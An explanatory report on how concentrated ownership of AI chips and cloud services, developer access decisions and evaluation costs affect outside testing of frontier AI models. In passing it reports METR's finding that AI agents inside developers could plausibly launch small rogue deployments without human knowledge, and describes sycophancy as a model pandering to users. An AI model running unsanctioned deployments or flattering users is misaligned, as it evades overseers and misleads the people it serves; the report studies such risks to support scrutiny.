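# Does concentrated control of compute limit external scrutiny of frontier AI models?

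## What outside scrutiny of a frontier model requires

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies build and run them on very large numbers of specialised chips. "Compute" means those chips and time on them. A small group of companies owns or reserves most of the compute used for this work, and some of those companies also develop the models.

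External scrutiny is the testing of a model, or of its developer's safety practices, by people outside the company, such as academic groups, non-profit evaluators and government institutes. Developers also test their own models, but they do so while competing on capability and speed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) argues that this conflict of interest pressures internal safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early. It also cites cases where government institutes in the United Kingdom and the United States tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed.

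### Whose chips do the work

A developer trains a model by using software to adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well on a vast body of examples. Running the finished model to get outputs is called inference. The model processes text as tokens, each a short word or part of a word, and every token takes some chip time. Most testing is inference. The tester writes tasks, sends them to the model many times and scores the outputs. Some tests also require fine-tuning, a short further round of training on data the tester chooses.

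The weights of a closed model stay on machines that the developer or its cloud partner controls. A tester sends requests through an interface called an API, those machines do the computation, and the tester pays by the token or draws on donated credits. So the tester of a closed model needs no chips, only money and the developer's continuing consent. With an open-weight model it is the other way round. Anyone can download the weights and look inside, but the tester has to buy or rent enough chips to hold and run the model. (Some cloud companies host open-weight models and charge by the token. That saves the tester the chips, but usually hides the internals again.)

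A tester can therefore be blocked in three ways, which people often confuse. Chips may be scarce, so that nobody has capacity to sell at the going rate, or the provider caps how many requests each customer may send (a rate limit). Chips may be available, but at a price the tester cannot afford. Or the developer may refuse access, in which case more money or computing capacity does not help. Refusal matters most for anyone who wants to see more than outputs. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) notes that an outside investigator who starts with inputs and outputs can go deeper only if whoever holds the model cooperates.

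### Four kinds of scrutiny

The most common form of outside scrutiny is testing a released model through its API. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers. This is black-box access, meaning that the tester sees only inputs and outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, since it yields direct evidence about the system and carries fewer risks than deeper access. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that safeguards on a released model can hide what it could do without them, and that rate limits can keep a tester from running enough trials for a statistically sound result.

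Rare behaviour takes many more trials to detect. If a model does something dangerous in one run out of a thousand, the chance of missing it in *n* independent runs is 0.999 to the power *n*, so a tester needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. That is practical when each run is one short question, but a budget or rate limit that suits most customers may be too low when each run is a task of several hours, in which the model takes many steps with software tools.

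Testing before release can remove some of these obstacles, if the developer agrees. The developer may supply a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. It may switch off the classifiers, which are separate filters that screen the model's inputs and outputs. It may also show the chain of thought, the working text that the model produces before its answer, which helps testers tell whether the model is refusing a task or is unable to do it. Even with this access, testers may be short of time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had one week. In a week, testers can run existing tools but usually cannot design new ones or repeat a test that failed. If the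 window is longer, however, the developer may keep changing the model and release a different version from the one the evaluators saw.

White-box access gives the tester the model's weights, its activations (the intermediate numbers the network computes) and its gradients (which show how a small change in an input or a weight would change the result). It also lets the tester fine-tune the model. Grey-box access gives part of this, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next token.

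Review from inside the company covers more than a single model. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways a correct finding about one model can mislead people about its developer. A company runs many versions at once, and the evaluators may have seen the best-behaved one. Relaxing a filter or connecting a new tool can make last month's result obsolete. If stored weights are poorly secured, a thief can run them without the public product's safeguards. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. An inside reviewer therefore needs logs, incident reports, interviews with staff and the company's compute records, because unexplained chip time may point to an undisclosed training run.

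For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the non-profit evaluator access to their most capable internal models and non-public information on how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", which run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust. Nobody could have established this through a public API. The companies could not veto the report, but any of them could have withdrawn partway through without saying so publicly. METR also acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected some of its judgement calls, including how hard it pushed back on redactions. Evaluators have since negotiated longer stays. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from Apollo Research, describes one that places six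 people inside OpenAI for four months.

| Kind of scrutiny | Compute | Permission | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model, through its API | Inference on the provider's chips, at a price per token | An ordinary account, which the provider can close | Public documents | As long as the model stays available |
| Before release | Inference on the developer's chips, with generous rate limits | A specific agreement | Safeguard settings, chain of thought, some internal results | One week in some cases; 20 business days in the EU code |
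| White-box study | Inference, gradients and fine-tuning, on the developer's chips (closed) or the tester's (open-weight) | Consent to reach the internals (closed); a licence at most (open-weight) | Code, training settings, documentation | Weeks to months |
| Review from inside | Enough to repeat the company's own tests | Access close to an employee's | Internal models, logs, incidents, compute records, interviews | Months or longer |

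### Why the depth of access matters

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the general case for deeper access. When it was published, outside audits of leading models relied, as far as the public knew, on black-box testing and limited documentation. The paper starts from the fact that a model accepts too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all. A black-box tester therefore has to guess which inputs matter, and the result partly reflects that guess. Testers can show that a failure exists by producing it, but without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can rule one out.

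Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user. An auditor could compare the model's answers to conservative and liberal users and find no difference, but would have checked only a sample. The evidence is stronger if no classifier can tell from the model's internal activations which kind of user is present, because the model then seems to lack the information it would need to pander. Fine-tuning matters for a similar reason. Researchers had already shown that a small number of harmful examples could undo almost all of a language model's safety training, so a model that refuses a request in a black-box test may still be able to fulfill it.

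Casper and colleagues add a category they call outside-the-box access, which covers training data, code, documentation and the results of internal tests. Testers can't get any of these just by having chips, so someone with a downloaded open-weight model and plenty of compute may still not know what went into its training.

Access and compute can partly replace each other, which makes it harder to tell which one is limiting scrutiny. Some black-box attacks estimate a model's gradients by sending many queries, whereas a tester with white-box access could calculate them directly. A tester who can read token probabilities also needs less repeated sampling to estimate how often a model would give a certain answer. Refusing deeper access therefore increases the compute needed to reach the same finding, so a large compute requirement is not in itself a sign that chips are scarce.

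In *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), mathbabe, a working black-box auditor, was not persuaded by the paper's case for deeper access and thought it typical of academics writing about work that mostly happens outside academia. The objection seems strongest when an auditor knows in advance which inputs matter, as with a tool that scores job applicants. It is weaker for a general-purpose model, which people may ask for almost anything.

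Developers' more practical worry is that weights or trade secrets will leak. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors can do white-box study while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Auditors could run their own analyses through an API that doesn't let them copy the model, or work in a secure room on site, under confidentiality duties like those of financial auditors. They concede that designing such an API is an open research problem, since some seemingly harmless outputs would let an auditor reconstruct parts of the model. Nearly two years later, Brundage and colleagues still found grey-box and white-box access "highly limited".

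### Five causes of the gap between insiders and outsiders

*Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from mid-2026, lists five reasons why outsiders may have worse access to models than a developer's own staff, starting with the one the writer expected to matter most. The writer was thinking mainly of outsiders who use models to speed up their own research. One commenter pointed out that studying the models is a different activity. The ranking may not apply to that work.

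The first obstacle to outside scrutiny is that some models are not released. According to the post, the most powerful internal models were not available to the public at any price in late June 2026. The post gave the class of Anthropic's Mythos model as an example and predicted that this class would reach the public within weeks. It also predicted that governments would make releases harder over time.

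A company may also release a model months after its own staff get it, which is called deployment lag. The post illustrates this with a forecast for early 2029 in which the best internal model speeds up software research 84-fold. An outsider would get a ninefold speed-up from a model three months older, and a 3.3-fold speed-up from one six months older. These figures are speculative, and the writer thought they overstated the gap. But a lag matters for scrutiny even if progress is slow, because the company may be relying on a model that no outsider has examined.

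The comments suggest that safeguards, the third cause, are a bigger problem than the writer expected. A researcher at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrusted AI systems under control, reported that cybersecurity safeguards had been "a huge issue" for that work, including on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Apollo Research had no access to a version of Anthropic's Fable model without its strict filters on AI research. Developers can remove such restrictions for testers, as OpenAI did when it gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol to test before release.

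The fourth cause is cost and rate limits. A tester who needs the 3,000 runs in the earlier example but can afford 300 has about a one in four chance of seeing the dangerous behaviour. *Model access for third-parties* predicts that prices will rise as models use more chips and those chips have more valuable alternative uses, but suggests that philanthropists could cover the bill if developers sold access without a markup.

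The last item is elicitation techniques, the methods for drawing out a model's full ability. The main example is fine-tuning, or training a model further on a particular kind of task, which staff can do and outsiders often cannot. The writer did not expect this to hold outsiders back much. That may be right for people who use models as assistants, but the commenter who drew the distinction thought fine-tuning and access to internals were much more important for people who study models. Casper and colleagues' argument suggests the same.

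Only cost and rate limits follow directly from scarce or expensive compute. The other four seem to be mostly decisions by a developer or a government, though compute may influence some of those decisions too. For example, a company might withhold or delay a model because it lacks the chips to serve customers.

### The causal chain

The claim that concentrated control of compute limits scrutiny has three steps, each causing the next. First, a few companies control the supply of compute. Second, outside testers face prices they cannot afford, or need permission from a company that can refuse it. Third, the price or the refusal makes them test less or test worse, with fewer runs, shallower access or a later start.

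Each link could fail while the others hold. Supply might be concentrated and testing still affordable. Prices might be high because of a global chip shortage, which would hurt testers even if a hundred companies sold compute. A developer might refuse access to protect its secrets or avoid embarrassment, and would do the same if it rented every chip in a competitive market. But if only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, concentration makes a refusal more damaging, because a tester whom one of them turns away has few comparable models left to study. More access may also not produce better scrutiny if testers lack the staff to use it. To establish that concentration limits scrutiny, a study would have to show that the same testers would get more or better access if control of compute were less concentrated and everything else stayed the same.

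## Measuring how concentrated the supply of compute is

The first step in that chain, that a few companies control the supply of compute, is clearly true at some stages of supply and debatable at others. Compute reaches a tester through a series of sales. Chip factories, the most important of which belong to the Taiwanese company TSMC, make accelerators (chips specialised for AI) for the companies that design them, such as Nvidia. Cloud companies buy accelerators and rent out time on them. AI developers rent that time or buy their own chips, train models, and sell access to the models. A company with a large share of one of these markets may sell nothing in the next.

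### Which market, and for which buyer

Competition authorities define a market by what buyers could switch to. In the usual test, they imagine that a single company controls every seller of a product and raises the price by about 5%. If the rise would be unprofitable because too many buyers would switch to something else, the market definition is too narrow, so they add the nearest substitute and repeat the test.

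How concentrated the supply is depends on the buyer. Someone who rents chips to run an open-weight model can move from Amazon to a smaller cloud, with some trouble. A business that uses a chatbot to answer its email can often switch to another developer's model. But an evaluator who wants to know whether a particular closed model would help someone build a biological weapon can't study a competitor's model instead. The developer is that evaluator's only supplier. The big clouds host models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but the developer still decides which version to supply.

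*Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* (2025), an OECD background paper for competition officials, covers the physical layers of AI infrastructure. In three of them, a single company reportedly has a share of more than 80%: the Dutch firm ASML in advanced lithography machines (which print circuits onto silicon), TSMC in making advanced AI chips, and Nvidia in graphics processors for AI. In high-bandwidth memory, chip-design software and cloud services, the top three companies in each layer together have over 60%. The OECD warns that it did not test whether any of these layers is a market in the economic sense.

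### The index and the American thresholds

The standard measure of concentration is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, or HHI. Take each seller's share of the market in percent, square it, and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and ten equal sellers score 1,000. Squaring gives large sellers most of the weight. One company with half the market contributes 2,500 points, while ten companies with 5% each together contribute 250. Gaps in the data on small firms therefore have little effect on the score. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized sellers that would produce the same score, which is easier to picture.

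The December 2023 merger guidelines from the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission classify a market as highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is above 1,800. The agencies generally treat 1,000 to 1,800 as moderately concentrated. They presume that a merger is harmful if it adds more than 100 points and either leaves the market above 1,800 or gives the merged company over 30% of sales. The 2010 guidelines set the threshold for "highly concentrated" at 2,500, so the label depends partly on which guidelines are used. These thresholds are rules of thumb for judging mergers, and a company does not violate them by winning enough customers to push a market past 1,800.

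### Working it out for cloud services and chips

The newest cloud shares come from the analysts at Synergy Research Group. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, gives them for the third quarter of 2026, when businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure. Amazon had 26%, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. Alibaba and Oracle had 4% each, SpaceX (which now owns the AI developer xAI) 3%, and Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce 2% each. Twelve more companies had about 1% each. The sum is:

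676 + 361 + 256 + (2 × 16) + 9 + (3 × 4) + (12 × 1) = 1,358

The companies in that sum account for about 90% of spending. If the remaining 10% belongs to firms with less than 1% each, it adds at most 10 points, so the index is about 1,360. This is well inside the moderate band and equivalent to a market with seven or eight equal sellers. If Amazon bought CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips, the index would rise by 104 points (twice the product of the two shares). Neither American presumption would apply, because the index would stay below 1,800 and Amazon's share below 30%.

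That result depends on treating the world as one market. If the Chinese clouds sell only in China and nobody else sells there, removing them and rescaling the other shares raises the index to about 1,650. National figures can be even higher. In the United Kingdom, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Amazon and Microsoft each received between 30% and 40% of customers' spending. Those two shares alone contribute between 1,800 and 3,200 points to the index.

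Another problem is that Synergy's figures cover storage, databases and ordinary computing as well as AI chips. AI rental is growing much faster than the rest. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Growth Rate Rises Again in Q3; Biggest Ever Sequential Increase* reported that revenue from renting out graphics processors was growing by over 200% a year in late 2025. A company's share of all cloud spending may therefore be a poor guide to its share of AI rental. Still, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, thinks Amazon, Microsoft and Google are almost certainly the three largest AI clouds too.

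Accelerators look very different. Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* covers the fourth quarter of 2025 and counts in H100-equivalents, a unit that converts each chip into a number of Nvidia H100 processors according to its peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic. Nvidia shipped 2.96 million, or 65.5% of the total for the five designers included. Google shipped 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and Huawei 132,000. In percentages that is roughly 65.5, 21.6, 5.0, 4.9 and 2.9, so the index is:

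4,290 + 467 + 25 + 24 + 8 = 4,814

This is about what two equal sellers would produce, and it exceeds both the current and old American thresholds. It may still understate concentration for buyers who want to own chips, because the OECD found that the big technology companies had typically offered their custom chips only through their own clouds. Leaving out Google and Amazon for that reason raises Nvidia's share to 89% and the index to about 8,000. The companies' practice may change, since Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026. Voronoi's figure of 65.5% for Nvidia is lower than the OECD's figure of over 80% mostly because the OECD counts only graphics processors.

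The leadership of TSMC, a chip manufacturer further up the supply chain, said in 2024 that 99% of the world's AI accelerators used its technology. Treated as a market share, that figure gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 9,800, close to the maximum of 10,000.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates who owns the AI chips that companies have built up over several years, which sales in one quarter do not show. It draws on company accounts, analysts' reports and data on large data centres. Google owns the most, with the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, or roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute. Its own chips, called TPUs, account for almost 4 million of that total. Chinese companies together own just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and any compute they rent abroad.

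Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together owned 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. If Google has 25% and the other four split the remaining 46% equally, the five contribute about 1,150 points to the index. An uneven split would add more, so this is a minimum. It is in the same range as the cloud figure.

| What the shares measure | Largest shares | HHI |
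|---|---|---|
| Manufacture of AI accelerators, 2024 | TSMC 99% | about 9,800 |
| Accelerators shipped, Q4 2025 | Nvidia 65.5%, Google 21.6% | about 4,800 |
| The same, without Google's and Amazon's chips | Nvidia 89% | about 8,000 |
| Cloud services worldwide, Q3 2026 | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% | about 1,360 |
| Ownership of AI compute, end of 2025 | Google 25%, next four 46% | at least 1,150 |
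| Access to one closed model | its developer 100% | 10,000 |

Chip ownership differs from chip use, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's frontier lab about 1 million and SpaceX 0.6 million. The estimates have wide ranges, and DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

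Those five add up to about 6.1 million. If Google's 5 million is a quarter of the world's total, the five labs were using about 30% of all AI compute. Epoch AI separately estimated that their combined share was probably below half, though it might grow. Much of the rest goes to other cloud customers, or to jobs like choosing which posts and advertisements people see. A handful of large companies own most of the world's AI chips, and only some of those companies are leading developers.

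### Companies that supply their own competitors

An index for a single layer does not capture ties between layers, such as vertical integration, in which one company operates at several stages of supply. Google designs accelerators, runs data centres, rents out cloud capacity, trains the Gemini models and builds them into Search and Android. Nvidia has expanded from chips into networking equipment, software and models.

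The OECD sees benefits in this kind of integration. An integrated company can coordinate its investments and avoid adding one profit margin on top of another. A large company entering a neighbouring layer may also be the only realistic challenger there, as Google is to Nvidia. The danger is foreclosure, where a company uses its strength in one layer to shut out rivals in another. It might refuse to supply them, or sell a product they need only in a bundle. Foreclosure can be profitable even if it loses money at first, because the company faces fewer rivals later.

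Investments also tie the layers together. Amazon put another $4 billion into Anthropic in November 2024, and Anthropic named Amazon's cloud as its primary training partner. Microsoft has had a partnership with OpenAI since 2019. *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that all three of the largest clouds are significant investors in Anthropic. Google therefore rents computing capacity to a competitor that it partly owns. The essay argues that such ties put the cloud giants largely beyond the reach of conventional antitrust enforcement. The OECD, more cautiously, notes that partnerships can give developers compute they could not afford to build, and that authorities would have to examine each deal separately.

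Long contracts matter at least as much for a newcomer. Oracle agreed to supply OpenAI with $300 billion of computing over five years. Nvidia agreed to buy, through 2032, any capacity that CoreWeave doesn't sell. Market shares based on revenue count chips reserved for years ahead the same way as chips that anyone can rent today. The index for capacity still open to new customers could be well above or below 1,360.

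### The cost of changing supplier

Even seven or eight equally sized sellers put little pressure on one another if their customers can't switch. Cloud providers often charge egress fees when a customer moves data out. They also give discounts to customers who commit to a minimum spend, and their services use proprietary interfaces that don't work elsewhere. The main obstacle to switching chips is CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its processors. Developers have built so many tools on it that moving to another designer's chips can mean rewriting a lot of code. A company that runs its own data centre may also have to change the power and cooling systems.

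The CMA finished its investigation of the British cloud market in July 2025. It found that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider in a year, and it objected to egress fees, technical barriers and the way Microsoft licenses its software for use on rival clouds. The decision did not order Amazon or Microsoft to change anything, but it recommended that the CMA investigate, early in 2026, whether they have "strategic market status" in cloud services. Under a 2024 law, the CMA can impose tailored conduct rules only on companies it has designated as having this status.

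The European Union set general rules in its Data Act, which has applied since September 2025 and requires cloud providers to remove obstacles to switching. Providers can require at most two months' notice and must normally complete the move within 30 days. They may charge no more than their own costs for the switch, and nothing from 12 January 2027, though they may still recover the cost of transferring data when a customer uses two clouds side by side. These rules help people who rent chips, but they don't oblige a developer to let anyone test a model.

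### The argument that AI is not a natural monopoly

The most developed argument against worrying about concentration comes from two academics, a philosopher and a lawyer. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, respond to legal scholars who expect AI to go the way of the railways. A natural monopoly exists when one company can serve the whole market more cheaply than two could. In symbols, the cost C of supplying a total quantity Q₁ + Q₂ satisfies

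C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

This often happens when a business is expensive to set up and cheap to run. AI seems to fit this pattern, since training a model costs a lot and answering one more question costs very little.

Goldstein and Salib reply that the fixed cost matters relative to the size of the market. Training GPT-5 may have cost around $1 billion. Running OpenAI's models for users cost perhaps $5 billion, and the company expected over $13 billion in revenue in 2025. They say fixed costs on that scale do not keep competitors out.

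Goldstein and Salib also think that followers can catch up cheaply. By one estimate they cite, the cost of training a model to a given level of performance halves every eight months. Because performance rises only slowly as training compute grows, a company that spends much less can still get close to the leader. They give the example of DeepSeek, which reported in late 2024 that it had trained V3 for just over $5 million. OpenAI had spent over $100 million training GPT-4, the best language model of 2023, and V3 was much better. Critics objected that DeepSeek's figure leaves out the cost of the research behind V3. Goldstein and Salib agree, but reply that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too, and that anyone can now repeat what DeepSeek did. They argue that the railways would not have been much of a monopoly either if the cost of laying track had halved every eight months.

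The opposing scholars also rely on network effects: more users supply more data, which improves the model, which attracts more users. Goldstein and Salib think this loop has weakened because developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to success. Well-designed problems matter more for this than users' conversations. Some customers also prefer Claude's manner while others prefer ChatGPT, which leaves room for several companies even if one is cheaper.

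Goldstein and Salib's essay cites market evidence on leadership, prices and entry. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have each had a plausible claim to the best model at some point in the past few years. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for its o3 model and, later in 2025, $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5. In 2017 Google had the key invention, the money and the data centres, and looked like the obvious future monopolist, but two start-ups overtook it. Goldstein and Salib think some market power may even be useful, because the hope of temporary profits encourages firms to innovate. They would leave the market alone for now.

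### How the argument holds up

Goldstein and Salib write about the market for models. They deliberately exclude chips, cloud services and any effects of vertical integration, and they agree in a footnote that the chip and cloud markets look "somewhat concentrated", substantially more so than the market for models. So their essay does not contradict an index of 4,800 for accelerators. People who cite it as showing that compute is competitive are citing it for a claim that Goldstein and Salib don't try to prove.

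The essay's conclusion about models seems right, but one of its steps looks weak. Its $1 billion figure for GPT-5 covers only a training run. Developers also have to pay for the experiments that precede it, and these belong with the fixed costs because they don't get more expensive as more people use the product. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, and that in 2025 it split its compute about evenly between research and serving users. That implies about $8 billion for research and training in 2025, against revenue of a little over $13 billion. The fixed cost of competing at the frontier is therefore several times what the essay suggests. Still, at least five companies have been willing to pay for compute on a comparable scale, which is hard to reconcile with a natural monopoly.

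If costs halve every eight months, a follower can reach a fixed level of performance about 2.8 times more cheaply each year, but the leaders are also spending more. Josh You finds in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending on compute rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and that OpenAI's is tripling annually. Some of that money pays for serving customers, but the leaders are still spending far more on their next model while followers catch up with last year's. A model that matches last year's is good enough for most businesses, but not for an evaluator who needs to examine the newest one.

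New companies are entering the cloud market, but the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google has hardly moved. CoreWeave went from "a virtual standing start" to more than $1.5 billion in quarterly revenue and a place among the ten largest providers in two years, according to Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. SpaceX and Anthropic entered the top ten in the third quarter of 2026. The three leaders' combined share was 61% in the third quarter of 2023, 62% a year later and 63% the year after that, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), and it is now 61% again. The newcomers have grown along with a market that doubled in two years, without taking much share from the three leaders. Among those three, Amazon lost three percentage points over the past year and Google gained three, which alone lowered the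 index by about 80 points.

Some of the new cloud providers are also less independent than they look. Synergy lists Anthropic and OpenAI as cloud providers, but both own very little of the hardware they use, so much of their new cloud business presumably runs on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's chips. CoreWeave owns its chips, but Nvidia is its supplier, its investor and its guaranteed customer. Microsoft rents capacity from some of the newer clouds and resells it. The five largest owners also increased their share of all AI compute by eight percentage points in under two years. Part of that increase is Meta's, which has no cloud business, so it doesn't strictly conflict with the growth of new cloud companies. But anyone who argues that these companies have spread control of chips more widely has to explain the increase.

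Google accounts for over a fifth of chip shipments, which makes it a serious competitor to Nvidia, but it is also one of the largest buyers of Nvidia's chips. AMD and Amazon each have about 5% of shipments. Researchers still make little use of the alternatives to Nvidia. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts the chips named in published papers. In a year, mentions of AMD's chips rose from 251 to 472 and mentions of Huawei's Ascend 910 rose from 137 to 213, while mentions of Google's chips fell by 7%. Nvidia's chips are still mentioned far more often than any of these.

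Nobody knows how many of the new entrants will last. Synergy's chief analyst expects many to struggle to make a profit and the market to consolidate. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a crash like those that followed the railway booms could let the dominant companies absorb their weaker rivals. The cloud index could then rise quickly, even though several small purchases might each stay under the thresholds that trigger a presumption of harm.

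### A competitive market can also be sold out

None of these numbers measures scarcity. A market of a hundred clouds with a thousand chips each would have an index of 100, which is highly competitive. If customers wanted 150,000 chips at the current price, every cloud would sell out and the price would rise until demand fell to 100,000. An academic group may well be among the buyers who drop out, even though no seller has any power over the price. Splitting each cloud in two would not add any chips. If a single cloud owned all 100,000 chips and left a third of them idle to keep its price up, the same academics would go without, but a competitor or a regulator could help them at once.

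The present shortage looks more like the first case at the cloud layer. *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud*, by the newsletter writer Sean (2026), describes all three of the largest clouds as short of capacity in the third quarter of 2026. The CMA had already found that supply of AI chips failed to keep up with demand for three years. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by Josh You, calculates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Sellers expanding at that rate are probably not restricting output to keep prices high.

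Market power is harder to identify at the chip layer. Nvidia keeps over 70% of its revenue after the direct cost of its products. That margin could reflect market power from its 65.5% share, but a company in a competitive market can also earn large margins while demand exceeds supply. If Nvidia's margins stay that high once TSMC and the memory makers have caught up with demand, market power is the better explanation. New chip factories take years to build, so that evidence may not be available for a long time.

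Shortage and concentration also affect each other. A shortage can let new sellers in. The OECD notes that several smaller data-centre companies won large orders because AI developers were buying whatever capacity they could find. But a seller that can't serve everyone, and doesn't raise its price until demand falls, has to choose whom to serve, and it may put its own models, its partners or its biggest customers first. About half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue comes from its top four or five customers, according to Epoch AI. So if a tester can't rent chips this month, that alone is weak evidence of market power. The evidence would be much stronger if the cloud provider had chips available at the going rate but kept them for a company it partly owns.

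## Working out what an independent evaluation costs

A tester who finds someone willing to sell still has to pay, and the bill can be anything from a few dollars to more than $10 million. For most tests it follows from one formula:

cost = tasks × runs per task × tokens per run × price per token + staff + human baselines

A run is one attempt by the model at one task. Staff write the tasks, build the software that connects the model to its tools, and check the results. A human baseline measures how well or how quickly skilled people do the same tasks, and an evaluator needs it to interpret the model's score. Providers charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads, so "tokens × price" has to be calculated separately for each kind and then added together.

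### How many runs a finding needs

Suppose a model succeeds about half the time, and an evaluator wants to know the rate to within 5 percentage points. If the true rate is *p* and the evaluator makes *n* independent runs, the observed rate has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). In about 95% of samples it falls within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. The evaluator therefore needs

1.96 × √(0.25/n) = 0.05

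which gives *n* = 384.2, or 385 runs. Halving the margin of error to 2.5 points takes four times as many. Comparing two models also takes more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between them, an evaluator needs nearly 1,600 runs of each.

Rare behaviour requires a different calculation. An evaluator who does 3,000 runs has a 95% chance of catching a failure that occurs once in a thousand runs. If none of the 3,000 runs fails, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. With one failure, the evaluator would need about 4,700 runs in total to support the same claim, and with two failures, about 6,300.

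These figures assume that the runs are independent, which repeated attempts at the same task usually are not. A model that fails a task once will probably fail it again. Suppose an evaluator reaches 385 runs by giving the model 77 tasks five times each, and results on the same task have a correlation of 0.5. The standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3, so the 385 runs are equivalent to about 128 independent ones, and the margin of error rises from 5 points to almost 9. Clean runs have the same weakness, since 3,000 clean attempts at one scenario are weak evidence about a different scenario. The remedy is to write more tasks.

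### What the runs cost

In late 2025, OpenAI charged $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5, and Anthropic charged $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 4.5. Both companies have since released stronger models, but these prices still work for examples because the cost of an evaluation changes in proportion to the token price.

A short question with 1,000 tokens in and 1,000 out costs about one cent on GPT-5 and three cents on Opus 4.5. An agent, which works through a task in many steps, costs far more than the length of its work suggests, because the model re-reads the whole record of the task before each step. Suppose each step adds 1,500 tokens to the record: 500 that the model writes and 1,000 that its tools return. Over 100 steps the model reads

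1,500 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) ≈ 7.6 million tokens

although the finished record is only 150,000 tokens long. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the reading. (This stops once the record reaches the longest text the model can handle. The agent's software then has to summarise or drop the older parts, and after that the cost grows roughly in line with the number of steps.)

Providers reduce this cost with caching. They store the calculations for text the model has already processed and charge about a tenth of the normal input price when that text is sent again. Caching cuts the cost of the 100-step run from $10 to about $1.60 on GPT-5, and from $39 to about $5.70 on Opus 4.5.

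| Test | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 385 short questions | $4 | $12 |
| 3,000 short questions | $34 | $90 |
| 385 agent runs, with caching | $620 | $2,200 |
| 3,000 agent runs, with caching | $4,800 | $17,100 |
| 3,000 agent runs, without caching | $29,900 | $117,400 |

Evaluators also have to check whether anything bad happened in those 3,000 runs, and they usually give much of this job to another model. Reading each record once takes 450 million tokens, which costs about $560 on GPT-5 or $2,250 on Opus 4.5.

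The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project led by researchers at Princeton University, is a real example from the low end of the cost range. In 2025 Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues made 21,730 agent runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service. They spent about $40,000, or $1.84 per run, which is close to the cached GPT-5 figure above. An even split would give each pairing of model and benchmark about 270 runs. That is enough to measure a 50% success rate to within 6 points and so to rank the models roughly. But if a behaviour never appeared in 270 runs, that would only show that its rate was below about 1.1%. The $40,000 excludes the researchers' time and the cost of writing the benchmarks, most of which already existed.

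### When people cost more than tokens

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a study in which METR prices expert time at $150 an hour. At that rate, a task that takes 40 hours to write costs $6,000, about as much as 1,000 cached agent runs on Opus 4.5. An evaluator with unlimited free tokens could therefore still have too few good tasks.

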